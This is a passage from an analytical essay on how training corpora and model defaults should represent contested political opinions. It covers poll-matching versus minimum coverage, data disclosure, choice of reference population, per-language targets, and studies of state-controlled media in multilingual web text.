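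| Documents on the question | Documents for the view if its share is 2% | Share needed for 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 500 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.05% |

If there are 5,000 documents on the question, matching supplies only a fifth of the documents the model needs for the view, so coverage requires giving the view five times its share of the public. With a million documents, matching supplies forty times as many as the model needs. The two targets therefore conflict mainly over questions that few people write about, such as a local planning dispute or a debate within a small religion.

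Reweighting can't always fix a shortage of text supporting a view. If only 100 documents support it, a developer can repeat each one five times to reach 500, but the extra copies contain no new arguments. The developer might have to look for more arguments in books and archives, or pay people who hold the view to write about it.

A developer could also combine the two targets by giving each view its minimum and dividing the remaining text according to the polls. Supporters of matching would still object. In the 5,000-document case, a base model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would give the 2% view in 10% of its answers, and people might think the view is far more popular than it is.

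That is a drawback for a base model, but it need not be one for an assistant. An assistant can explain a view without adopting it and, if the corpus also contains the poll results, can add that only about 2% of people hold it. The case for coverage therefore depends on post-training to separate what a model can explain from what it recommends.

Including a range of views also requires someone to decide which views are serious. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, warn that giving every opinion an equal chance to flourish could extend to defenses of Nazism, which might violate constitutions or human rights. A developer could count a view as serious if at least 1% of people hold it, but this would mean relying on polls again and would exclude new ideas. Experts could decide instead, but the developer would again face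 the problem of choosing them.

The definition can be fairly loose when text is plentiful, because including a doubtful view takes up only 500 documents out of a million, while leaving out a good one could mean that the model never explains it properly. With only 5,000 documents, the definition matters a great deal, since ten views at 500 documents each would use them all. Pollsters face a smaller version of this problem when they decide which answers to offer, so matching doesn't avoid it either.

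### Publishing the mix

People who disagree about the right proportions might still agree that developers should disclose them. Ceron and colleagues call for disclosure after finding more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset they examined. They want the composition of the data to be "documented and legible", so that people can attribute a model's behaviour to its source and audit it. They suggest that policymakers could require developers to explain particular choices in selecting pretraining text. They decline to recommend equal balance, because they think real political neutrality is impossible.

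Gururangan and colleagues likewise ask developers to justify which texts they include and exclude. Current disclosures often give much less information than this. Hickok quotes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, which says that the training data includes "diverse datasets", among them public information from the internet, material from partners and text from users. Readers can't tell from that description how much of the text favours a higher retirement age.

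A more useful document would give the corpus share *C*(*a* | *q*) for a list of contested questions and explain how the text was classified. Developers could publish these figures without releasing the text, although outsiders would then have to trust the count. The GSA clause described by FedScoop gives developers a modest incentive to release the training data too. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's requirements about foreign control down to fully open models, whose data, code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are all public. The exemption doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public.

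Documentation would make a model's behaviour easier to investigate, but wouldn't explain it by itself. Ceron and colleagues found that models' answers tended to take the same side as their training text, but they caution that this is a correlation. They did not test whether changing the text would change the model. If a model's answers oppose a higher retirement age and so does most of its corpus, the corpus is a plausible cause, but the position may have another source.

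Supporters of matching object that disclosure doesn't remove the skew. Someone who asks a chatbot about pensions won't look up a data card first, so answers that lean one way will have much the same influence whether or not the developer has disclosed the skew.

Defenders of disclosure can say that journalists and large buyers would read the table on everyone's behalf, and that developers would compete to offer a better mix. This might work if the available models differed. But Ceron and colleagues found much the same policy positions in pretraining datasets from different developers, so a buyer who disliked one mix might have little else to choose from.

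The better argument for disclosure is that every other target depends on it. A developer who wants to match a corpus to polls has to measure the corpus first, and anyone who doubts the result needs the measurements to check it. Publishing them also takes less work than rebuilding the corpus and doesn't commit anyone to a theory of fair representation. Supporters of matching have good reason to want disclosure too, even if they think it is only a start.

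### Leaving opinions until after pretraining

Developers could also keep the corpus broad and leave a model's opinions to be set later, in post-training or by the user's instructions. OpenAI's practice of revising its Model Spec after surveying the public fits this approach, as does the US order's exception for judgments that a user has asked for. Someone who asks for the best argument for a flat tax should get a one-sided answer, and the order allows it. OMB also suggests that agencies ask vendors about tools for customising a model's instructions, which would let two agencies give the same model different defaults.

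There are good practical reasons for waiting. Developers sell one model in many countries, and no single set of corpus weights can match public opinion in all of them. Opinions also change. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but rebuilding the corpus means repeating a pretraining run on trillions of tokens. A broad corpus is useful even when it contains views nobody wants the model to hold, because a model that was never trained on a conspiracy theory will struggle to recognise or answer one.

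Pretraining has already given the model political leanings by the time post-training begins. Ceron and colleagues found such leanings in most of the base models they tested. The Olmo 3 post-training data they examined contained less political text than the pretraining data, but that smaller amount leaned further in the same direction. A developer who puts off the question of opinions may never return to it, and the model's default opinions would then come from web text and example conversations that nobody chose for their politics.

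The Olmo team was mainly teaching its model to follow instructions, so this doesn't show that a deliberate effort to change a model's opinions would fail. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used further training to make models slightly less left-leaning. Jo's training on the Pew percentages also moved a small model closer to public opinion. Post-training can evidently move a model's opinions part of the way toward a target, but neither result shows that it can move them to any position a developer chooses.

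Letting users choose avoids the need for one answer that suits everybody, but many people will never open the settings, so the developer still has to choose a default. An assistant could instead try to infer each user's politics from past conversations, but the Princeton CITP study suggests that this risks repeating people's own views back to them.

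## Which people count: US adults, AI users or everyone

A developer who lets the public set a model's default opinions still has to choose which public. The target equation doesn't specify one, because *P*(*a* | *q*) can be the opinion distribution of any group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls whose values to follow "the important, unaddressed question". In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) collected 70 works on the subject and related topics. Only 29 met their requirement to specify both how a model should handle disagreement and which real people's answers define success.

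The main candidates for a general chatbot are US adults, the users of AI and everyone in the world.

| | US adults | AI users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | About 3% of the world's people | Anyone who talks to a model | About 8 billion people |
| Polling data | Thousands of questions, with answers by group | Polls of the public that also ask about AI use | Some questions in some countries |
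| Who is missing | Everyone abroad | People whom AI affects but who don't use it | In practice, people whom pollsters don't reach |

### One question, four targets

Suppose the world has two countries. Country A has 300 million people, 150 million of whom use AI, and 60% of its people agree with some statement. Country B has 1,200 million people, 240 million of whom use AI, and 20% of its people agree. Assume for now that AI users in each country agree at the same rate as everyone else there.

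| Reference population | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Country A alone | | 60% |
| All users | (150 × 60% + 240 × 20%) ÷ 390 | 35% |
| All people | (300 × 60% + 1,200 × 20%) ÷ 1,500 | 28% |
| Both countries equally | (60% + 20%) ÷ 2 | 40% |

Nobody changes their mind between one row and the next. Each row is a weighted average of the same two numbers,

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> × *P*<sub>g</sub>(*a* | *q*)

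where *P*<sub>g</sub> is the opinion distribution of group *g*, and the weights *w*<sub>g</sub> add up to 1. A poll can supply the opinions, but it can't tell the developer which weights to use.

A real survey question shows the same effect. Pew has asked people in many countries whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for three of them. A strong economy mattered more to 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians. These figures are at least three years old, so they may not describe opinion today.

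If only Americans count, "a strong economy" gets 41%. If the three countries count equally, it gets 58%, and if they are weighted by population (roughly 340 million, 85 million and 145 million), it gets 53%. So a model that matched Americans would favour democracy more often than the economy, while one that matched all three countries would favour the economy slightly more often. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, far below all three figures.

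### US adults

The best argument for using US adults is that pollsters know so much about them. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues assembled 3,362 questions from Pew and the General Social Survey, a long-running University of Chicago survey. They had about 70,000 records of how one group answered one question, which works out to around 21 groups per question. Santurkar and colleagues had used as many as 60 groups for OpinionQA.

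The data are also fairly precise. Suh and colleagues resampled the original OpinionQA respondents and found an average Wasserstein distance of 0.031 between each sample's answers and the full results. Assigning equal probability to every possible answer gave a distance of 0.178, so sampling error is small compared with an uninformed model's error.

The quality of American polling is a good reason to test a matching method on US data first. It could also justify a US target for a product sold only in the United States, or for a question that concerns only that country, such as whether to change Social Security. But it doesn't give Americans a claim to set the defaults for everyone else, so a US target for a chatbot with users all over the world would need some further argument.

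### AI users

AI users are an appealing choice because they read the answers, and any company would want to know what its customers think. But nobody has a stable list of users, and even estimates of their number depend on how pollsters ask, as the surveys on election information showed.

A developer would also have to decide whether someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who chats all day. Counting conversations instead of people would repeat the problem with web text, where the people who write the most have the most influence.

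AI users are also self-selected, so their opinions can differ from those of the general public. Suppose the 240 million users in country B are younger and richer than the rest of its population, and 40% of them agree with the statement instead of 20%. The user average is then 48% instead of 35%, even though only about 20% of country B's population agrees. A developer would have to poll users separately from the general public in every country to detect such differences.

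The group of users can also change quickly, perhaps because of the model itself. If people in B find its answers foreign and half of them stop using it, B has 120 million users left. The user average then rises from 35% to 42%, even if nobody in either country changes their mind. A developer who updated the target would move the model further from B's view, which might drive away more users in B. The users might also change again while the developer rebuilt the corpus.

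### Everyone, as far as surveys reach

Counting everyone avoids these problems in principle, but no survey covers the whole world's population. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to compare a model's answers with world opinion. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has asked people in many countries about politics, religion and morals since 1981.

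For each question, the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the answers from each country, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let *P* be the country's distribution, *M* the model's, and *H* the distribution halfway between them. The distance is

√(½ Σ *P* × log₂(*P* ÷ *H*) + ½ Σ *M* × log₂(*M* ÷ *H*))

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The similarity score is 1 minus the distance, averaged over the questions. On the democracy question, if we count every other reply as a vote for democracy, the model scores about 0.55 against the United States and 0.22 against Russia. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the answers, so "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as it is from "strongly disagree".

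The model came closest to people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This fits its training, since most of its pretraining text was in English and most of its human feedback came from North Americans. But the researchers tested only one model and didn't vary its training text, so they could not separate the two causes.

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved towards that country's opinions, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, nearly the same share as among Americans. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default, and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. It had apparently learned a stereotype of Russian opinion. The researchers made no claim about how closely a model should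 match each country, and acknowledged that a national average hides disagreement within the country.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested more models, eight in all, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. They used the same Wasserstein-based score as OpinionQA. GPT-5 had the highest average over all countries, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's scores varied by country.

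| Country | DeepSeek-R1's score |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.897 |
| Chile | 0.895 |
| Germany | 0.854 |
| China | 0.817 |
| Myanmar | 0.788 |
| Egypt | 0.786 |

A model from a Chinese company thus matched the opinions of Americans more closely than those of Chinese people, so its developer's nationality is a poor guide to whose opinions it reflects.

Liu and colleagues asked the models to write out percentages based on their "understanding of how humans may respond". These scores therefore reflect the models' estimates of human opinion rather than the views they express to users, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the earlier scores. The estimates are closer to opinion in the United States than in Egypt.

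A high score can also mean that a country's opinions are fairly typical. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues compared each country with the average human opinion distribution in the survey. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as that average was, and closer than the average to some other developed countries. It was further than the average from most countries, including Chile. Three of the eight models were no closer than the average to any country. Matching world opinion would therefore bring models closer to most countries and leave them about as close to the United States, although they would move further from a few rich countries.

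The two studies differ on whether asking a model questions in the local language brings its answers closer to local opinion. Durmus and colleagues tried Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found no such effect. Liu and colleagues tried eight languages, mostly with the survey's own translations, and found an improvement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They used newer models and a different method, so both results may be right. Neither study settles whether a developer should match a language's speakers or a country's residents.

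Even the best international data have large gaps. A commonly used version of GlobalOpinionQA covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries, but it has answers for only about 11% of the possible question-country pairs (28,763 of 273,528). The average question has results from 14 countries, so a developer who wants to match the world on that question has to ignore the other 117 or guess what people there would say. Opinions may also have shifted since the data were collected. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, for example, ran from 2017 to 2022.

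### Weighting by size, equally or inversely

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to make such guesses with language models. The method divides a country into groups by age and gender and, where relevant to the question, by education, religion or ethnicity. A model invents a typical member of each group, writes several opinions that person might hold, and predicts how someone with each opinion would answer the survey. The method then averages the predictions within each group and combines the group averages.

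They tried three ways of combining them. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is a group's share of the population and there are *n* groups, the group's weight is

- *w*<sub>i</sub> when groups count by size
- 1 ÷ *n* when they count equally
- (1 − *w*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (*n* − 1) when they count inversely, so that smaller groups get more weight

For a question about Germany's influence in the European Union, the method divided Belgians into 29 groups. These are the weights for two of them.

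| Group in Belgium | By size | Equally | Inversely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men aged 15–64 with higher education | 11.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Muslim women aged 15–64 who did not finish upper secondary school | 0.4% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

Weighting by size gives the women almost no effect on the result, but their views still appear about as often as they do in Belgium. Equal weighting multiplies their influence by more than eight. Inverse weighting adds only a little to that, because with 29 groups the largest and smallest get nearly the same weight. Inverse weighting matters far more when there are few groups. Suppose three groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of a country, and 20%, 30% and 90% of their members support some policy. National support is 26% when weighted by size, 47% with equal weights and 57% with inverse weights, so the extra weight on 5% of the population turns a clear minority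 view into a majority.

Equal weighting worked best overall in the tests. With one of the four models that Wu and colleagues used, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the survey results was 0.284 when groups were weighted by size, 0.2757 with equal weights and 0.2758 with inverse weights. The researchers were trying to predict ordinary national survey results, so weighting by size would have given exactly the right answer if the predictions for each group and the group sizes had all been correct. It did worse because the predictions were less accurate for larger groups. This result alone is therefore not a reason to count minorities more heavily, and Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

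Equal weighting also depends on how a developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits Christian men into northerners and southerners, Christian men as a whole get twice the weight for the same number of people. The same can happen with countries. The World Values Survey lists Hong Kong and Macau separately from China, Puerto Rico separately from the United States, and Northern Ireland separately from Great Britain. An equally weighted average of its 66 places would therefore include three from China and one from India, and would give tiny Andorra as much weight as India.

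None of these rules ensures that a model describes minorities correctly. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the overall figure of 50%. In their tests, Wu and colleagues found larger errors for individual groups (0.267) than for whole countries (0.211). A developer who checks only the national figure could easily miss the errors for individual groups.

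A minimum amount of text for each view would more directly address the worry that a model will never learn a small group's views. Even with the estimates, countries that lack polls would still need them. Wu and colleagues warn that the method can reproduce stereotypes and shouldn't replace surveys. Using it to set a target would also mean relying on one model's estimates to correct another model's opinions.

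### What the EU rule requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules on how representative training data must be for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the system is to operate, and take account of the geographical setting.

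This is a sensible way to decide which people count for a narrow product. If a bank in Portugal uses a model to assess loan applications, the relevant people are the applicants, even though the bank's staff are the users. A data set about American borrowers would be a poor fit, however large it was.

The rule does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to the regulation, late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight caused difficulties.

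Even when it applies, Article 10 doesn't specify whose opinions a general model should match. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. According to Legal 500, they must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. None of these duties specifies a reference population.

Extending Article 10 to general models wouldn't be enough either. Under the rule, the relevant people depend on a system's intended purpose, and a chatbot that helps with homework, divorces and tax returns has no single purpose. The article also doesn't mention opinions. Its explanatory recital, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that good data should help a system perform safely and avoid unlawful discrimination. A hiring tool could need many examples of older applicants to judge them accurately,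 regardless of their opinions on immigration.

### Who has a claim to be counted

The bank example suggests a general principle that the people a model affects should count. Users have some claim under that principle, but so do other people the model affects. A tenant whose landlord asks a chatbot about evictions may have more at stake than the landlord.

Counting the people a question affects works best for local questions. A developer can use different populations for different questions, so the French could set the target for the French retirement age and the Japanese for theirs. But many questions cross borders. One item in the World Values Survey asks whether employers should favour people of "this country" over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The answer affects people who hope to immigrate, but a national poll leaves them out. Climate change affects nearly everyone, including people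 too young to answer a poll.

Effects also differ in size, and no survey measures them. A person who loses a pension because of a model's answer presumably deserves more weight than one who only reads the answer. The principle would also let a developer choose its reference population by choosing its market, because a model sold only in country A affects hardly anyone in country B.

Another possibility is to count the people under the relevant government. They live under its laws and, in a democracy, can vote to change them. This makes sense for an agency that uses a model to answer questions about benefits, since the agency is already accountable to those people. The case is much weaker for a commercial chatbot, because a US company's duty to obey US law doesn't put its users in Egypt under the authority of American voters. If the developer's home public had the right to set the defaults,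 Americans who use DeepSeek would have to accept Chinese public opinion as the right target, and probably few of them would. A company that sells in both the United States and the European Union also has to obey two sets of rules, so the principle gives it two publics and no way to combine them.

The people who wrote the training text have a different sort of claim, because the model wouldn't exist without their work. That could be a good reason to pay them or let them withdraw their text, but not to let them set the proportions of opinions. Most of them wrote to inform or persuade their own readers, and they never agreed to represent anyone. Counting each author once would limit the influence of the most prolific writers, but it would still leave out everyone who wrote nothing.

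Each principle gives a clear answer in some cases, but a general model has to handle all of those cases at once. A developer can check how much the choice of population matters by calculating the target for several populations before using any of them. If 55% of people in country B agreed with the statement instead of 20%, every method in the invented example would give between 56% and 60%, so the choice would matter little. With the original figures, most people in country A agree with the statement but 72% of all people do not, so the choice of population can determine whether the target is above or below 50%.

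## Speakers of each language and text controlled by governments

A developer could avoid choosing one public for the whole world by giving each language its own target. Polish text would match the opinions of Polish speakers, Thai text would match those of Thai speakers, and so on. For each language *L*, the condition is

*C*<sub>L</sub>(*a* | *q*) = *P*<sub>L</sub>(*a* | *q*)

where *C*<sub>L</sub> counts only documents in that language and *P*<sub>L</sub> is the opinion distribution of the people who speak it.

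This method is appealing because people usually ask questions in their own language, so the people whose opinions set the mix of views would be roughly the people who read the answers. The views of a small country with its own language would no longer be outweighed in a world average. The method also suits developers, who already sort web pages by language. But it requires a model's answers in a language to depend mainly on text in that language, which is partly true.

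### Speakers, countries and writers

Many languages are spoken in several countries. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so an opinion target for Portuguese text would be close to Brazilian opinion, and someone in Lisbon who asked the model about abortion would get a mostly Brazilian mix of views. Spanish has no such dominant country, so a developer would have to decide how much weight to give Mexico, Spain and Argentina.

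A language's speakers can also be a minority within one country. Most Afrikaans speakers live in South Africa, but only about one in ten South Africans speaks it at home. A model that matched the opinions of Afrikaans speakers would give them their own minority's views, even on questions the whole country has to settle.

People also write online in languages other than their first. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives page counts for FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text in languages other than English. It has 59.5 million pages in Swedish and 22.1 million in Hindi, although Swedish has about ten million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, has five times as many pages as Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. Poor internet access and the collection's filters probably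 explain some of these differences, but many educated Indians and Nigerians also write in English.

If people who write online only in English have different opinions from other speakers of their first language, the text in that language will misrepresent its speakers. Suppose a language has 100 million speakers, and 20 million of them write online only in English. If 70% of that group and 40% of the others support a policy, 46% of all speakers support it, but the text in their own language shows 40% support. The views of the 20 million are in the English part of the corpus, mixed in with everyone else's.

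A poll of all the speakers could correct that error if they answer honestly. Governments that control what people publish make both the text and the polls harder to trust.

### Scripted news in Chinese web text

Waight, Yang and colleagues published the most thorough paper on this problem, *State media control influences large language models*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that a government can influence a model by shaping the text its developer collects, without regulating the developer. They tested this idea in six studies, five of them about China.

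The first study looked for state-coordinated media in training text. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that overlapped with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name.

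Two research assistants checked a sample of the matches. Among pairs just above the researchers' threshold for a match, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did. Most matches shared only some passages, and only 12% came from websites that the researchers could identify as belonging to the government or a news outlet. Official wording had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked only the government's own sites would leave most of it in the training text.

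The researchers found that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state text but not copies of Wikipedia. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to 1.

Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised phrases from state media. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases had more possible endings than the common phrases, many of which were standard website notices. This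 suggests that the models didn't complete the state phrases simply because official slogans are easy to guess.

### Training a model on the scripts

To test whether government-controlled text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues' third study continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 extra documents. One was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled papers, and the third on ordinary Chinese web text with the state-coordinated matches removed. All three then had the same short post-training in English.

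The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answers were more favourable to China than the original model's. After a version was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Training on the unscripted news or the ordinary web text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

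The test counts how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, though some of the changes were large. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web text still described it as autocratic.

The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, which the articles were written in. It was also clear in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in English. This supports the idea that text in a language mostly affects answers in that language. But the effect in traditional Chinese is a problem for a target based on speakers, because people in Taiwan use traditional characters, and text from Beijing would affect the answers they get.

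Waight and colleagues warn that their experiment may not resemble commercial training. The text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, and they added the scripted news at the end, whereas a developer would normally mix it with the other training text. The result did hold for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It became weaker when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese, so later training can offset some of the effect.

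### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The researchers translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of either. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

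The researchers then used a model as the judge to compare more systems.

| Model | How often the answer about China was more favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but did not consistently do so for the United States or Britain. The developer matters as well as the language. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English.

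People might not ask chatbots the sort of questions that political scientists write, so for the fifth study the researchers took 822 real questions about Xi or the Communist Party from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They found the same pattern. They estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the collection began with Chinese politics, and nearly half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

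The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of an official language. This let the researchers link the text in a language to one government, which would be impossible for Spanish or Arabic. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In countries with a free press, the two were about equal or the local-language answer was more critical. Questions about the United States showed no such pattern, so the models were not simply more positive in some languages.

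All the models in the *Nature* article are now old, so the team repeated its tests on current ones and described the results in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Across 38 countries, GPT-5.5 still favoured those in power more where the press was less free. The team found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence models, but expects them to try in future.

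Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone and that their comparison of countries shows only a correlation. They argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all six results. Their argument is persuasive about why answers differ between languages, because in the third study they changed the training text directly, and the scripts had a larger effect than other news on similar topics.

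The experiment doesn't show that the Chinese answers are further from the opinions of Chinese speakers than the English ones are. A supporter of separate targets could say that people in China may really think better of their government than English speakers do, in which case the model should answer more favourably in Chinese. Ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama's answers more favourable, and the experiment doesn't show whether the people who wrote that text were sincere, cautious or repeating what they had read.

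### State media in 114 languages

State media is a small share of China's web text because there is so much other text, but it can be a far larger share in smaller languages. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart for pages from state media websites. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They also used a public database to separate outlets with government-controlled editorial lines from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

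| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high figure in the first column doesn't always mean government control. The state media in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, comes from independent public broadcasters. The database doesn't label the Uyghur outlets outside the controlled group, so the remaining 41.5% may not be independent.

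The figures also include outlets of any government, not just that of the country where the speakers live, and none of this text is necessarily written by the speakers themselves. Nigeria's state outlets have only 323 pages in languages other than English, and all of them are controlled. Most of the state media in Hausa must therefore come from foreign public broadcasters. Some Uyghur pages may come from governments that oppose China's, since the database also lists Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that has published in Uyghur.

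The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites and not copies elsewhere. The actual share of state text in the smaller languages could therefore be well above the figures in the table.

Governments also write in languages that few of their citizens speak at home. The English collection has 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, more than from British ones. Li and colleagues sampled articles to compare the two sides of the war in Ukraine, and their sample included about 216,000 English articles from government-controlled Russian outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. In one Russian article, Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while in a Ukrainian one, Russia annexed it. If a developer counted English documents about Crimea, many would represent what the Russian government wants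 English speakers to think.

Controlled outlets accounted for 39% of the state media pages in English in 2013 and 93% by 2025. The increase came mostly in two jumps. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages stayed about the same. In 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, probably because publishers blocked the programs that collect web text. Publishers have good reasons to keep their work out of training data, but if mainly independent ones do so, a larger share of the remaining news comes from governments.

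The 93% is the controlled outlets' share of English state media, not of all English pages. State media fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures by the controlled shares shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, a much smaller change. The 93% also relies on the database's 2025 labels, which were applied to every year. Those labels count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled, while the earlier ones did not. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

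Li and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a choice between separate targets and a common one. They asked four models who owns each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries involved, and let the models look up state media before answering. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets and a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian ones. In the other, every question retrieved outlets from all the countries with a claim. Separate sources made every model's answers differ more between languages. The common pool made the answers more consistent, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia. These models were looking up articles, not training on them, but the experiment illustrates a drawback of separate targets, which is that a bilingual person can get different answers to the same question if each language reflects its own speakers.

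### What censors remove

A developer could try to delete state media from the training text, but this would not restore the documents that governments have censored. Suppose the speakers of a language write 1,000 documents about a policy, and the documents support and criticise it in the same proportions as the speakers do. Censors delete 300 of the critical documents, and the government then publishes 200 scripted articles in favour of the policy. If the developer deletes all 200 articles, 700 documents remain, and criticism is still underrepresented in them.

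| | In favour | Critical | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After the deletions | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| After the scripted articles | 800 | 100 | 89% |

Even if the developer finds and removes every scripted article, the share in favour only falls from 89% to 86%. To get back to 60%, the developer would have to count each surviving critical document four times. Those documents may also be the mildest, since the censors let them through, so repeating them wouldn't bring back the arguments the censors considered dangerous.

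The developer would also need to know that the right figure is 60%. In an open country, a poll could supply it. But people who are afraid to criticise a policy online may be just as afraid to criticise it to a pollster. If 90% of respondents say they approve, the censored corpus, at 89%, would seem to match public opinion almost perfectly, because the same fear had shaped both the poll and the text. A developer who had removed the scripted articles would then have to reduce the weight of the remaining criticism to reach the target.

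### How far to trust the polls

Researchers can estimate how much people hide their opinions by using a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups and show one group a list of, say, three harmless statements. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to say whether they agree with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.6 suggests that 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

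In China, list experiments find much less support for the regime than direct questions do. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey and found that direct questions produced estimates of support 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that about 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

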